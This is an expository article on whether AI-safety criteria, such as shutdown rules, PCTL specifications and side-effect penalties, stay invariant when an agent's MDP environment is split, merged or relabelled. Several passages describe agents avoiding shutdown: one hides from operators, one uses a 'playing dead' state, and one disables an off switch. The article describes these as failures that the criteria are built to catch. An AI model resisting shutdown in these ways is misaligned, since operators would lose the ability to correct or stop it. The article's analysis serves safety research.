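# Safety properties and equivalent reformulations of an agent's environment

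## Environments, equivalence and what invariance would mean

Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety that studies idealised agents mathematically, have proposed many formal criteria for safe behaviour. Some criteria reduce an agent's reward when it changes its surroundings more than its task needs. Others measure how much power an agent has in a given situation, or state conditions under which it lets people correct it or switch it off. Applying any of them requires a mathematical model of the agent's environment, and there are always many ways to write one. For example, a model might treat a garage as a single place or list its parking bays, and it might divide time into minutes or seconds. A criterion is *invariant* if its result is the same for every equivalent description of an environment.

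Renaming a room should not make a robot more dangerous, so it seems modest to require that safety properties be invariant under equivalent reformulations of the environment. How strong this requirement is depends on what "equivalent" means. Computer science has several precise definitions, which differ in how much they let a modeller change.

### Markov decision processes and labels

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$ (the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$), rewards $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the modeller has to put any relevant fact about the past into the state.

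A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The *value* of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from there on:

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(s,a)\Big(R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V^\pi(s')\Big).$$

An optimal policy has the highest value of any policy in every state. Its value function is $V^*$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards.

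Safety criteria often concern facts that the reward leaves out, such as whether a vase is intact or whether the agent is off. To express these criteria, the model needs *labels*, given by a function $L$ that assigns a set of facts to each state. Labels come from formal verification, where *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives "safe" and "goal" as typical examples. Work on AI safety also uses labels, sometimes without calling them that. For example, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, model shutdown as a set of "safe states" that the agent cannot leave, and let the modeller choose which states belong to the set.

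### A house with a garden and a garage

A small example can illustrate most of the argument. A robot starts at a fork, I. The left door leads through a hall X to a garden D, and the right door leads through a hall Y to a garage E. Each door locks behind the robot, and once it reaches the garden or the garage, it stays there. Its controller has six buttons, which work in every state, although most of them duplicate one another.

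Another modeller describes the same house in more detail, splitting the garage into six parking bays, $E_1$ to $E_6$, each with its own button. This description has ten states instead of five.

| State | Label | Five-state version | Ten-state version |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (fork) | none | buttons 1–3 lead to X, buttons 4–6 to Y | the same |
| X (left hall) | none | every button leads to D | the same |
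| Y (right hall) | none | every button leads to E | button $i$ leads to bay $E_i$ |
| D (garden) | "garden" | the robot stays | the same |
| E, or $E_1$ to $E_6$ | "garage" | the robot stays | the robot stays in its bay |

Rewards are zero for now. If the robot received a reward of 1 for each step in the garden, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the optimal values would be 10 in the garden, 9 in hall X, 8.1 at the fork, and 0 in hall Y and the garage. These values would be the same in both versions, and each bay would have value 0.

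### Isomorphism: renaming only

The strictest equivalence allows new names and nothing else. An *isomorphism* is a one-to-one correspondence $f$ between the states of two MDPs with

$$P'(f(s),a,f(s'))=P(s,a,s'),\qquad R'(f(s),a)=R(s,a),\qquad L'(f(s))=L(s).$$

Two models of a house are isomorphic if they differ only in that one calls a location "garden" and the other calls it "location 7". Something similar happens in practice when a sensor moves. In *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Mahajan and Zhang (2023) study agents that train with one kind of observation and then have to work with another. They treat the two settings as isomorphic MDPs, which requires them to assume that no observation comes from two different underlying states. A camera that cannot distinguish the garden from the garage violates this assumption because it hides information about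 the state instead of just relabelling it.

### Bisimulation: splitting and merging

No one-to-one correspondence exists between five states and ten, so renaming cannot connect the two versions of the house. Bisimulation can. An equivalence relation $\sim$ on states is a *bisimulation* if, whenever $s\sim u$, the following hold for every action $a$ and every class $C$ of related states:

$$L(s)=L(u),\qquad R(s,a)=R(u,a),\qquad \sum_{t\in C}P(s,a,t)=\sum_{t\in C}P(u,a,t).$$

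The last condition compares the probabilities of moving to a class and ignores which state in that class the agent reaches. Two states are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation relates them. The relation that pairs each state only with itself is always a bisimulation, as *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out, so the largest bisimulation is usually the interesting one.

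The definition applies to states within one MDP. To compare two MDPs, we combine their states into one set and look for a bisimulation on it. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) compares a model with its simplification this way. The two houses together have fifteen states. The candidate relation pairs the two forks, the left halls, the right halls and the gardens, and puts the single garage E in one class with all six bays. Labels and rewards agree within each class. Only the two right halls need a closer check. Button 4 leads to E in one and to $E_4$ in the other, but E and $E_4$ are in the same class, so both halls reach that class with probability 1. The same holds for the other five buttons. The ten-state version is therefore bisimilar to the five-state one.

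The bays are *copies*, meaning bisimilar states that differ only in name. Copies are common wherever a description includes details that don't affect behaviour. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *BIPACE*, encountered them while training language-model agents on simulated household tasks. An existing training method groups steps from different attempts for comparison only when the agent's observations match exactly. Early in training, 34.2% of these groups contained a single step, with nothing to compare it to. Grouping steps by the model's internal state, a rough proxy for bisimilarity, reduced that share to 17.3%.

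If every class of the largest bisimulation merges into one state, the result is the *quotient* of the MDP:

$$\bar P([s],a,[t])=\sum_{t'\in[t]}P(s,a,t'),\qquad \bar R([s],a)=R(s,a),\qquad \bar L([s])=L(s).$$

Here $[s]$ is the class of $s$, and the definition of bisimulation guarantees that the right-hand side is the same for every member of the class. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to find such quotients by starting with large blocks and splitting them only where necessary. Sorting the ten-state house by label gives three blocks, which are the unlabelled states {I, X, Y}, the garden, and the six bays. Hall X leads to the garden, hall Y leads to the bays, and the fork I leads back into its own block, so {I, X, Y} must be split into three. No other block needs splitting, so the quotient has five classes and is the five-state house.

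Bisimilar states need not be symmetric. *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Ravindran, 2004) gives an MDP in which one action leads to three intermediate states with unequal probabilities, and all three then lead to the same goal for the same reward. Swapping two of the three changes the transition probabilities, so the MDP has no symmetry, but all three are bisimilar and can be merged. This matters for testing criteria because a formula can be invariant under every renaming and every symmetry but not under splitting states.

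Milner and Park developed bisimulation around 1980 for the theory of concurrent processes, before it was used on MDPs. Larsen and Skou extended it to probabilistic systems in 1991, and Givan, Dean and Greig added rewards in 2003. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) reports that Givan, Dean and Greig considered several notions of state equivalence and judged bisimulation the most appropriate. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Panangaden and Precup) compares it with an alternative, trace equivalence, which requires only that two states produce the same distribution over observation sequences for each action sequence.

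### Homomorphism: recoding the actions

The robot makes only one real choice in the house, so the model doesn't need six buttons. A simpler model would have two actions at the fork, "left" and "right", and a single action, "on", in every other state. Bisimulation as defined above cannot match this version with the original, because it pairs each action with the action of the same name. It would fail even if the only change were to swap the two groups of buttons at the fork.

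Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, illustrate the problem with a grid that is symmetric about its diagonal. Going east from a cell A brings the agent one step closer to the goal, and so does going north from the mirror-image cell B. A and B play the same role, but bisimulation cannot merge them. Their remedy, which extends an idea from the theory of finite automata, is the *MDP homomorphism*. It consists of a map $f$ from the states of one MDP onto those of another and, for each state $s$, a map $g_s$ from the actions available in $s$ onto those available in $f(s)$, such that

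$$P'(f(s),g_s(a),f(s'))=\sum_{s'':\,f(s'')=f(s')}P(s,a,s''),\qquad R'(f(s),g_s(a))=R(s,a).$$

If states have labels, $f$ must also satisfy $L'(f(s))=L(s)$. In the house example, $g_I$ sends buttons 1–3 to "left" and 4–6 to "right", and $g_Y$ sends all six buttons to "on". The ten-state house with six buttons thus maps onto the five-state house with one choice.

Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, reached the same equivalence by starting from bisimulation. They loosened it so that any action of one state may match any action of the other, and proved that the states this "lax" bisimulation relates are exactly those that some homomorphism merges. Their example is a cross-shaped world with a rewarding centre and four arms of six cells each. No two of its 25 states are bisimilar in the strict sense. Under lax bisimulation, the four cells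 at each distance from the centre merge, leaving seven states.

The three equivalences nest if isomorphism only renames states. Renaming states is a special case of bisimulation, and merging bisimilar states is a homomorphism that leaves the actions unchanged. But Ravindran's definition of isomorphism also allows actions to be renamed, separately in each state. Isomorphisms of this wider kind are homomorphisms but not, in general, strict bisimulations.

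Homomorphisms preserve what an agent needs for planning. Ravindran proved that $Q^*(s,a)=Q^*(f(s),g_s(a))$, and that dividing each action's probability among the actions that map to it "lifts" an optimal policy for the smaller MDP to an optimal policy for the larger one. If the policy in the tidy house is to go "on" from hall Y, an agent following the lifted policy presses each of the six buttons with probability 1/6. The even division is a convention, and any other would work as well.

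He also proved that two MDPs with the same actions are bisimilar exactly when some third MDP is a homomorphic image of both, with the actions unchanged. To test a criterion for invariance, it is therefore enough to check that it does not depend on names and that it gives the same result for each MDP and its quotient, without comparing all pairs of equivalent descriptions. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, found a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two given MDPs are equivalent.

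All of these definitions require exact equality, so a tiny change in one probability can make two bisimilar states no longer bisimilar. Bisimulation metrics avoid this problem by measuring how far apart two states are.

### Equivalent with respect to what?

If we remove the labels from the five-state house and leave every reward at zero, the relation that puts all five states in one class is a bisimulation. Every button leads from every state into that class with probability 1, and all rewards are equal. The fork, halls, garden and garage therefore merge into a single state.

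Any MDP without labels and with constant rewards collapses in the same way as the house. Ferns and colleagues note this for a four-state example, in which all four states are bisimilar when the one potentially rewarding state gives no reward. The collapse also occurs in machine learning. In *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020), van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues train a neural network to find homomorphisms. They observe that mapping all states to one point can satisfy the training objective, especially when rewards are sparse, and they prevent this by adding a term that pushes randomly chosen states apart.

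Suppose a safety criterion depends only on the transition structure, meaning which states lead where and with what probability, and is invariant under bisimulation. Every environment with a given set of actions is then equivalent to the same one-state environment, so the criterion must give the same result for all of them, which makes it useless. A measure of side effects or power must therefore depend on something besides the transitions to be both informative and invariant.

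How many states merge depends on what the modeller asks the equivalence to preserve. If the robot earns 1 per step in the garden and there are no labels, hall Y merges with the garage, because the robot can earn no reward from either, and four states remain. With the labels "garden" and "garage", all five stay distinct. If each bay in the ten-state version had its own label, say because one has a charging point and another blocks a fire exit, the bays would no longer be copies and all ten states would stay distinct. Dean and Givan's method makes this dependence explicit, since it takes any starting partition of the states and returns the coarsest workable refinement of it.

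Labels can therefore encode much of what a safety property requires. One option Gunter and colleagues suggest is to count a state as safe only if the agent has shut down within five minutes of deployment. Each state must then record whether the agent met the deadline, so two shutdown states that otherwise behave identically will have different labels if only one met it. One could object that this makes invariance too easy to achieve, because whenever a criterion treats two supposed copies differently, its defender can add a label and say they were never copies. Adding a label is legitimate when it names something people care about, like the fire exit, but it is much less convincing when the only difference is that one modeller numbered the bays.

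### Same number, same ranking or same policy

Many criteria assign a number to each action in each state. The strictest form of invariance requires that number to be the same in every equivalent description. For a yes-or-no criterion, such as "the robot enters the garage with probability below 1%", the answer must be the same.

A weaker form of invariance requires only that equivalent descriptions rank actions the same way. Suppose a side-effect penalty is 0.2 for the left door and 0.4 for the right, and a new description doubles both. The left door still ranks as less disruptive. Preserving the ranking may be all a designer wants if the size of the penalty was arbitrary.

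One can also combine the criterion with the reward and require the optimal policy to be the same in both environments. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls this "optimal policy equivalence", meaning that a policy that is optimal in the simplified model should be optimal in the original, and treats it as the central challenge for simplified models in general.

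A reformulation can preserve the ranking of actions by penalty and still change the policy. If the left door brings a reward of 0 and the right door 0.3, with penalties of 0.2 and 0.4, the left door scores −0.2 and the right door −0.1, so the robot goes right. If the penalties double, the scores become −0.4 and −0.5, and it goes left. A designer can restore the original choice by halving the weight on the penalty. But if a new description kept the left door's penalty at 0.2 and cut the right door's to 0.1, the right door would have both the higher reward and the lower penalty, and no penalty weight, however large, would make the robot go left. The ranking can also change without affecting the policy, since actions the agent never takes can swap places. Of the three properties, only keeping the penalty values the same guarantees the other two.

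### Inputs carried along

Some criteria, such as "maximise expected reward", depend only on the MDP. Many safety criteria need additional inputs, such as a list of auxiliary rewards, a probability distribution over possible goals, an action designated as doing nothing, or a clock. It is not obvious what it would mean for applying such a criterion to two descriptions to yield the same verdict, because someone has to decide what happens to the additional inputs when the description changes.

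The natural rule is to translate these inputs together with the environment. If $r'$ is an auxiliary reward on the smaller MDP, the matching reward on the larger one is $r(s,a)=r'(f(s),g_s(a))$. For example, a reward for being in the garage becomes a reward for being in any of the six bays. Inputs translated this way are called *carried along*.

The translation can fail in the other direction. A reward for parking in bay 3 and nowhere else has no counterpart in the five-state house, which does not distinguish bay 3 from the other bays. Keeping that reward requires adding it to the list of things the equivalence preserves. Bay 3 then becomes a separate state from the other five bays, and the quotient has six states instead of five.

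Whether a criterion counts as invariant can depend on whether the goals are carried over to the reformulated environment or generated again from the same instruction. Suppose a designer wants to protect a range of possible goals, picks "be in state $s$" for each of the five states, and weights them equally, so the garage gets a weight of 1/5. If these goals are carried over to the ten-state version, the garage goal keeps its weight of 1/5 and is satisfied in every bay. But if the designer's instruction was "take one goal for each state, equally weighted", applying it again to the ten-state version produces ten goals, six of them in the garage, and the garage's share rises to 6/10 even though the house and the instruction are the same.

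## Safety rules that equivalent environments always share

A safety criterion that uses only an MDP's transitions, rewards and labels can be applied to an equivalent MDP without translating any other inputs. Many such criteria are invariant under bisimulation, including most rules that require an agent to avoid certain states.

### Equal values and equal probabilities

Let $V_n(s)$ be the most reward that the agent can expect to collect from state $s$ in $n$ steps. Then $V_0(s)=0$ for every state, and

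$$V_{n+1}(s)=\max_a\Big(R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{C}\sum_{t\in C}P(s,a,t)\,V_n(t)\Big),$$

where $C$ runs over the classes of a bisimulation. Bisimilar states have the same $V_0$, since it is always zero. Now suppose they have the same $V_n$. Then $V_n$ takes a single value on each class, so the inner sum depends only on the total probability of moving into that class. Two bisimilar states agree on these totals and on the immediate reward, so each action is worth the same in both, and they have the same $V_{n+1}$. By induction they agree for every $n$. As $n$ grows, $V_n$ approaches the optimal value $V^*$, so they agree on that too.

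The same argument works for the probability of reaching a labelled set. Let $T$ be the set of states with some label, and let $p_n(s)$ be the highest probability with which any policy reaches $T$ from $s$ within $n$ steps. In $T$ itself $p_n$ is always 1. Elsewhere $p_0$ is 0 and

$$p_{n+1}(s)=\max_a\sum_t P(s,a,t)\,p_n(t).$$

The induction step is as before, but the base case now requires the assumption that bisimilar states have the same labels. Without this assumption, their $p_0$ could differ.

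Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lowest probability of ever reaching $T$, and subtracting that from 1 gives the agent's best chance of avoiding $T$ forever. For a combined goal, such as reaching the garden without entering the garage, we fix $p_n$ at 0 in the states to avoid. Recoding the actions also leaves these probabilities unchanged, because under a homomorphism every action in one MDP has a counterpart in the other, so the maximum is over the same numbers.

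### Lifting a policy

So far this concerns the best and worst that any policy can do. Designers also want to know what one particular policy will do, and they may have found it by planning in the quotient. Lifting, which Ravindran used for optimal policies, works for any policy $\bar\pi$ of the quotient. The lifted policy is $\pi(s,a)=\bar\pi([s],a)$ or, if the smaller model also recodes actions, any $\pi$ with

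$$\sum_{a:\,g_s(a)=b}\pi(s,a)=\bar\pi(f(s),b)$$

for every action $b$ of the smaller model. The agent then moves between classes with the same probabilities in both environments and expects the same reward at each step. Repeating the induction with an average over actions instead of a maximum shows that $\pi$ and $\bar\pi$ have the same value and the same probability of reaching any labelled set.

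The reverse is not true, because a policy in the full environment can treat copies differently. Suppose we split the fork in the house into two copies, and a policy goes left from one and right from the other. The agent then enters the garage with probability 0 from the first copy and 1 from the second, although the two are bisimilar. So a verdict about a fixed policy is guaranteed to be the same for bisimilar states only if the policy treats copies alike.

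Merging two states can also be unsafe if they look alike only under the agent's current policy. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes an agent whose internal representation merges two states. One action earns 2 in the common state and $-2/\epsilon$ in the rare one, which occurs with probability $\epsilon$. As long as the agent almost never takes this action, the two states have nearly the same value. If it then discovers the reward of 2 and starts always taking the action, it does so in both states because it can't tell them apart. With $\epsilon=0.1$, it gains 2 nine times out of ten and loses 20 otherwise, an average of −0.2. Bisimulation would keep the states apart because it compares rewards for every action, however rarely the agent takes it.

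A weaker test is whether merged states share an acceptable action. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) checks whether all states that produce the same observation have a common choice whose loss is within a permitted limit. Passing this test may be enough for control, but the merged states can still disagree on some labelled safety rules.

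### Rules written in temporal logic

A single proof can show that every rule in some formal language is invariant, which avoids repeating the induction for each rule. Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner did this in the 1980s for transition systems, which have states and actions but no probabilities. The version of their language with labels builds formulas from labels using "not", "and" and phrases of the form "some $a$-step leads to a state where $\varphi$ holds". Bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas. Conversely, if each action has only finitely many possible outcomes in each state, any two states that satisfy the same formulas are bisimilar.

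The first half of this result also holds for some much richer languages. *A modal approach towards substitutions* (Tu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) adds operators that repeatedly redefine which states have a given label. The resulting logic can describe the winning positions of a board game, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula in it is satisfiable. Its formulas are still invariant under bisimulation.

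Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a standard language for specifying properties of MDPs. Its central formula, $\mathcal P_{<q}(\varphi_1\,\mathsf U\,\varphi_2)$, means that under every policy the probability that $\varphi_1$ holds until $\varphi_2$ becomes true is below $q$. Other versions use a different inequality or limit the number of steps. Bisimilar states satisfy the same PCTL formulas, as Song, Zhang and colleagues (2011) note in *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata*. The proof can start with the innermost subformulas and work outwards. If the states satisfying $\varphi_1$ make up whole bisimulation classes, and so do those satisfying $\varphi_2$, then both formulas behave like labels and the earlier argument about reaching a labelled set applies.

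The converse holds when the agent has no choices, but Song and colleagues show that it fails for environments with choices. In their example, a state $s$ offers two choices and a state $r$ offers the same two plus a third. Each choice leads at random to one of three final states with different labels.

| Choice | Final state 1 | Final state 2 | Final state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (in $s$ and $r$) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
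| Second (in $s$ and $r$) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Third (only in $r$) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For any set of final states, the third choice gives a probability within the range set by the other two, so it never changes the highest or lowest probability. No PCTL formula therefore distinguishes $r$ from $s$. But $r$ and $s$ are not bisimilar, because no random mixture of the first two choices reproduces the third.

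Rewards can reveal the difference. If the final states have rewards of 2, −1 and 1, the first two choices each have an expected reward of 0.7 and the third has 0.8. A criterion that considers many possible goals can therefore distinguish environments that satisfy the same PCTL rules, and still be invariant under bisimulation. PCTL also cannot express rules that compare several runs, such as "the agent behaves as it would if nobody were watching".

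### One rule in both versions of the house

Consider the rule that the agent must enter a forbidden state with probability below 0.01. In PCTL this is

$$\mathcal P_{<0.01}(\text{true}\ \mathsf U\ \text{forbidden}).$$

Suppose the garage is forbidden. A PCTL formula covers every policy, including those that send the robot right at the fork, so the rule fails there in both versions of the house. It holds in the left hall, which leads only to the garden, and fails in the right hall.

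We can also apply the limit of 0.01 to a single policy. Suppose that at the fork the robot presses each of buttons 4, 5 and 6 with probability 0.01, and otherwise goes left. In the right hall it presses each of the six buttons with equal probability. In the five-state version it enters the garage with probability 0.03, which breaks the rule. In the ten-state version it enters each of the six bays with probability 0.005, for a total of 0.03, so it breaks the rule there too.

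A small change to the rule's wording makes the two versions disagree. Suppose the rule requires the probability of entering each forbidden state to be below 0.01. The policy still fails in the five-state version, where the only forbidden state has probability 0.03. The same behaviour passes in the ten-state version, which divides the garage into bays only on paper, because no single bay has a probability above 0.005.

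The first rule concerns the whole garage, but the second concerns individual states, and a single bay is only part of a class. In general, a rule about reaching or avoiding a set of states is safe to transfer only if the set consists of whole equivalence classes, meaning that it contains every state bisimilar to any state in it. If the set contains only part of a class, some bisimilar states already differ at $p_0$, so the base case of the induction fails.

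### Simplified models that allow too much

A model that is simpler than the environment but not equivalent to it may still be useful if one of the two can imitate the other. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Chadha and Viswanathan, 2008) uses a one-way relation called *simulation*. A state $u$ simulates $s$ if they have the same labels and $u$ can match every choice in $s$ with one that leads, with the same probabilities, to states that simulate the original outcomes. But $u$ may also have choices that $s$ lacks.

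Suppose we merge the two halls of the house into one, from which the robot may go to either the garden or the garage. The simplified house simulates the real one, but it also contains routes that the real house doesn't have, such as going through the left door and ending up in the garage.

In the simplified house, a robot that has entered the garden never enters the garage. This must also be true of the real house, because every real route has a counterpart in the simplified one. The simplified house also satisfies the rule that a robot in a hall can still reach the garden, but in the real house this is false in the right hall. The extra routes in the simplified house made this second rule easier to satisfy, although they could only have made the first one harder.

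Chadha and Viswanathan prove both directions in general, by induction on the length of the formula. If $u$ simulates $s$, any rule in their "safety" fragment of PCTL that holds in $u$ also holds in $s$. These rules cap the probability of an event under any policy. Rules in their "liveness" fragment, which require some policy to make an outcome likely enough, transfer only from $s$ to $u$. This matters for oversight because "the operators can still get the robot to its off state" is a liveness claim, and a simplified model could make it appear true by including routes that the real environment lacks.

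A failed safety check in the simplified model can also be a false alarm. Chadha and Viswanathan's method extracts a small MDP that breaks the rule and checks whether the real system can behave that way. If it can't, the method splits some of the merged states and reruns the safety check.

For a possibility to transfer from the model to the environment, the environment must simulate the model instead. *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes how control engineers use such relations to turn a policy for a finite model into one for a continuous system. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses this approach to show that, under the translated policy, the real system meets its specification with at least the probability calculated for the model.

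### When "off" and "idle" merge

The most serious failure occurs when the equivalence preserves rewards but not labels. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for finishing a job by pressing any of six buttons. Buttons 1–3 also switch it off, while buttons 4–6 leave it idling in the building, where it can move around but gets no further reward.

If bisimulation compares only rewards and transitions, "off" and "idle" are bisimilar, because both give zero reward forever, whatever the action. The quotient has two states, "job unfinished" and "no more reward", so a rule such as "the robot is off at the end with probability at least 0.99" cannot be expressed in it. A policy that always presses button 1 always shuts the robot down, yet it has the same value as a policy that always presses button 6, which never does. If we also merge the six buttons into one action and lift the resulting policy by dividing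 its probability evenly among them, the robot switches off half the time. The lifted policy is guaranteed to be optimal, but that guarantee doesn't cover shutdown.

If the idle robot could earn a reward later, the two states would not be exactly bisimilar, but they might still be close enough to cause trouble. Gunter and colleagues, who define bisimulation without labels, construct a "playing dead" state that the agent can escape with a small probability $\delta$ at each step, for a reward of $\delta$. If $\delta$ were zero, this state would be bisimilar to real shutdown. When $\delta$ is small but positive, the two are nearly bisimilar, yet nearly optimal policies in the modified environment never shut down. Gunter and colleagues exclude such cases from their stability theorem by requiring a minimum distance between safe and unsafe states.

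For exact equivalence, adding the label "off" solves the problem. In the job example, "off" and "idle" then stay separate, buttons 1–3 no longer do the same thing as buttons 4–6, and the quotient has three states. The modeller has to add the label before merging, since nobody can recover the distinction from the quotient.

Readers can't tell from the word "bisimulation" alone whether an author has done this. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) require both equal labels and equal rewards in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, but note that one can relax either condition depending on the behaviour of interest.

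### Verifying a learned policy

Delgrange and colleagues use these ideas to check policies that neural networks have learned. Such a policy is too complex to verify directly, and the environment may have infinitely many states. Their method learns a finite model, a map from real states to model states, and a simplified ("distilled") policy that acts on the model states. A verification algorithm then calculates how likely that policy is to fail in the model. An earlier version of the method appeared in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees*, and the newer version distils policies up to ten times faster.

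To preserve safety labels, the method represents each model state as a string of bits and copies the labels directly from the real state into bits reserved for them. States with different labels therefore cannot merge. The guarantee applies only to the distilled policy, which must act the same way in all merged states, whereas the original network might not.

The team tested the method on five standard control tasks. Depending on the task, failure meant entering an unsafe position, missing a goal or not staying in a safe region.

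| Task | States in the model | Failure probability in the model, discounted | Bound on transition error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.032 | 0.40 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.002 | 0.65 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.070 | 0.13 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.54 |

The failure probabilities look low, but they are discounted with $\gamma=0.99$, so a failure after 100 steps counts only about 0.37 as much as an immediate one. The models are also only approximately equivalent to the environments. If the transition error is $L$, the theory bounds the average gap between the discounted probabilities in the model and in the environment by $\gamma L/(1-\gamma)$. For CartPole this bound is about 40, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The experiment therefore shows that the verification procedure works on the model, but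 its figures provide no useful guarantee for the real task.

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues extended the approach to a grid of rooms patrolled by moving adversaries in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024). They explicitly assumed the whole-class condition, under which a state is a target exactly when its model state is, and likewise for bad states. They trained one policy for each exit direction and used the learned models to plan a route through the rooms. With nine rooms, 11 adversaries and three lives, the agent reached its destination in about 70% of runs. The model predicted a discounted success probability of 0.43, but the measured figure was 0.01. Discounting gives less weight to slow successes, so the low figure is compatible with the 70% success rate, but the model greatly overestimated how quickly the agent would succeed.

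## Side-effect penalties when states are split or merged

Side-effect penalties are meant to discourage damage that nobody listed in advance. For example, such a penalty should keep a robot carrying a box across a room from breaking a vase on the way, even though its reward doesn't mention vases. The penalties below compare what the agent can still reach or achieve after an action with what it could have reached or achieved otherwise. Some of them average over all the states of the model, and that average can change when a modeller splits a state into copies.

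### What the penalties measure

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) builds a penalty from a baseline state $s'$ and a measure $d(s;s')$ of how far the current state $s$ deviates from it. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus $\beta\,d(s;s')$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The baseline can be the starting state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted ("inaction"), or the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing on only its latest step ("stepwise inaction").

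Two of their measures depend on reachability. Let $N_\pi(x;y)$ be the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$. The reachability of $y$ from $x$ is

$$\rho(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb E\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

with a discount factor $\gamma_r$ of at most 1. In the undiscounted case, $\gamma_r=1$, this is the agent's best chance of ever arriving. *Unreachability* is

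$$d_{UR}(s;s')=1-\rho(s;s').$$

It is meant to catch irreversible actions, but it reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent can't get back to the baseline. Breaking one vase therefore costs as much as breaking a hundred, and an agent that has to break something for its task has no reason to spare the rest. *Relative reachability* is meant to fix this by averaging the loss of reachability over all states:

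$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\big(\rho(s';x)-\rho(s;x),\,0\big).$$

A hundred broken vases put more states out of reach than one does, so they cost more.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$ and a no-op action $\varnothing$. If $Q_i$ is the optimal action value for $r_i$, the agent maximises

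$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The designer doesn't need to know the correct reward. The designer hopes that if the agent stays able to pursue many goals, it will also stay able to pursue the correct one once someone specifies it. The penalty takes an absolute value, so it counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that hides from its operators to avoid shutdown becomes better able to pursue most goals, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that gain.

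Krakovna and colleagues compare states instead of actions. They average $|V_i(s')-V_i(s)|$ over the auxiliary rewards $r_i$, where $V_i$ is the optimal value for $r_i$. Relative reachability is close to a special case that has one auxiliary reward for reaching each state and counts only decreases in value.

### The gridworld comparison

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of the three measures and the baselines by training a simple learning agent on small grids. For each penalty on each grid, they tried eight values of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 300, kept the best, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They used a performance score, hidden from the agent, that was 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the unsafe one.

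| Grid | Unsafe behaviour | Penalties that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking a dish off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it | Relative reachability and attainable utility with the starting-state baseline |
| Vase | Rescuing a vase from a belt for a reward, then putting it back to break | With the inaction baseline, discounted unreachability and relative reachability, and all versions that penalise gains as well as losses |
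| Box | Pushing a box into a corner from which the agent can't retrieve it | Unreachability with every baseline |
| Off switch | Disabling the switch so as to finish the task | With the inaction baseline, the versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that penalise only losses |

Unreachability passed the sushi test only because its penalty was constant. The belt moves whatever the agent does, so the starting state is always out of reach and the penalty is always 1, which gives the agent no incentive. Relative reachability and attainable utility passed the first three tests when combined with stepwise inaction. For the off-switch test, results were available only for the other two baselines.

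Relative reachability succeeds on the box grid because pushing the box into the corner makes more states unreachable than pushing it to the right. Once the box is in the corner, the agent can't reach any state in which the box is elsewhere. Krakovna and colleagues ran each grid in a single encoding, so we can't tell from their results what happens when an equivalent description changes how many states each push makes unreachable.

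### Splitting the garage

In the house with the garden and the garage, undiscounted relative reachability gives both doors the same penalty when the baseline is the starting fork. From the fork, the robot can reach all five states. After it takes the left door, it can still reach the left hall and the garden but not the fork, the right hall or the garage, so the penalty is 3/5. After it takes the right door, it can no longer reach the fork, the left hall or the garden, so the penalty is also 3/5.

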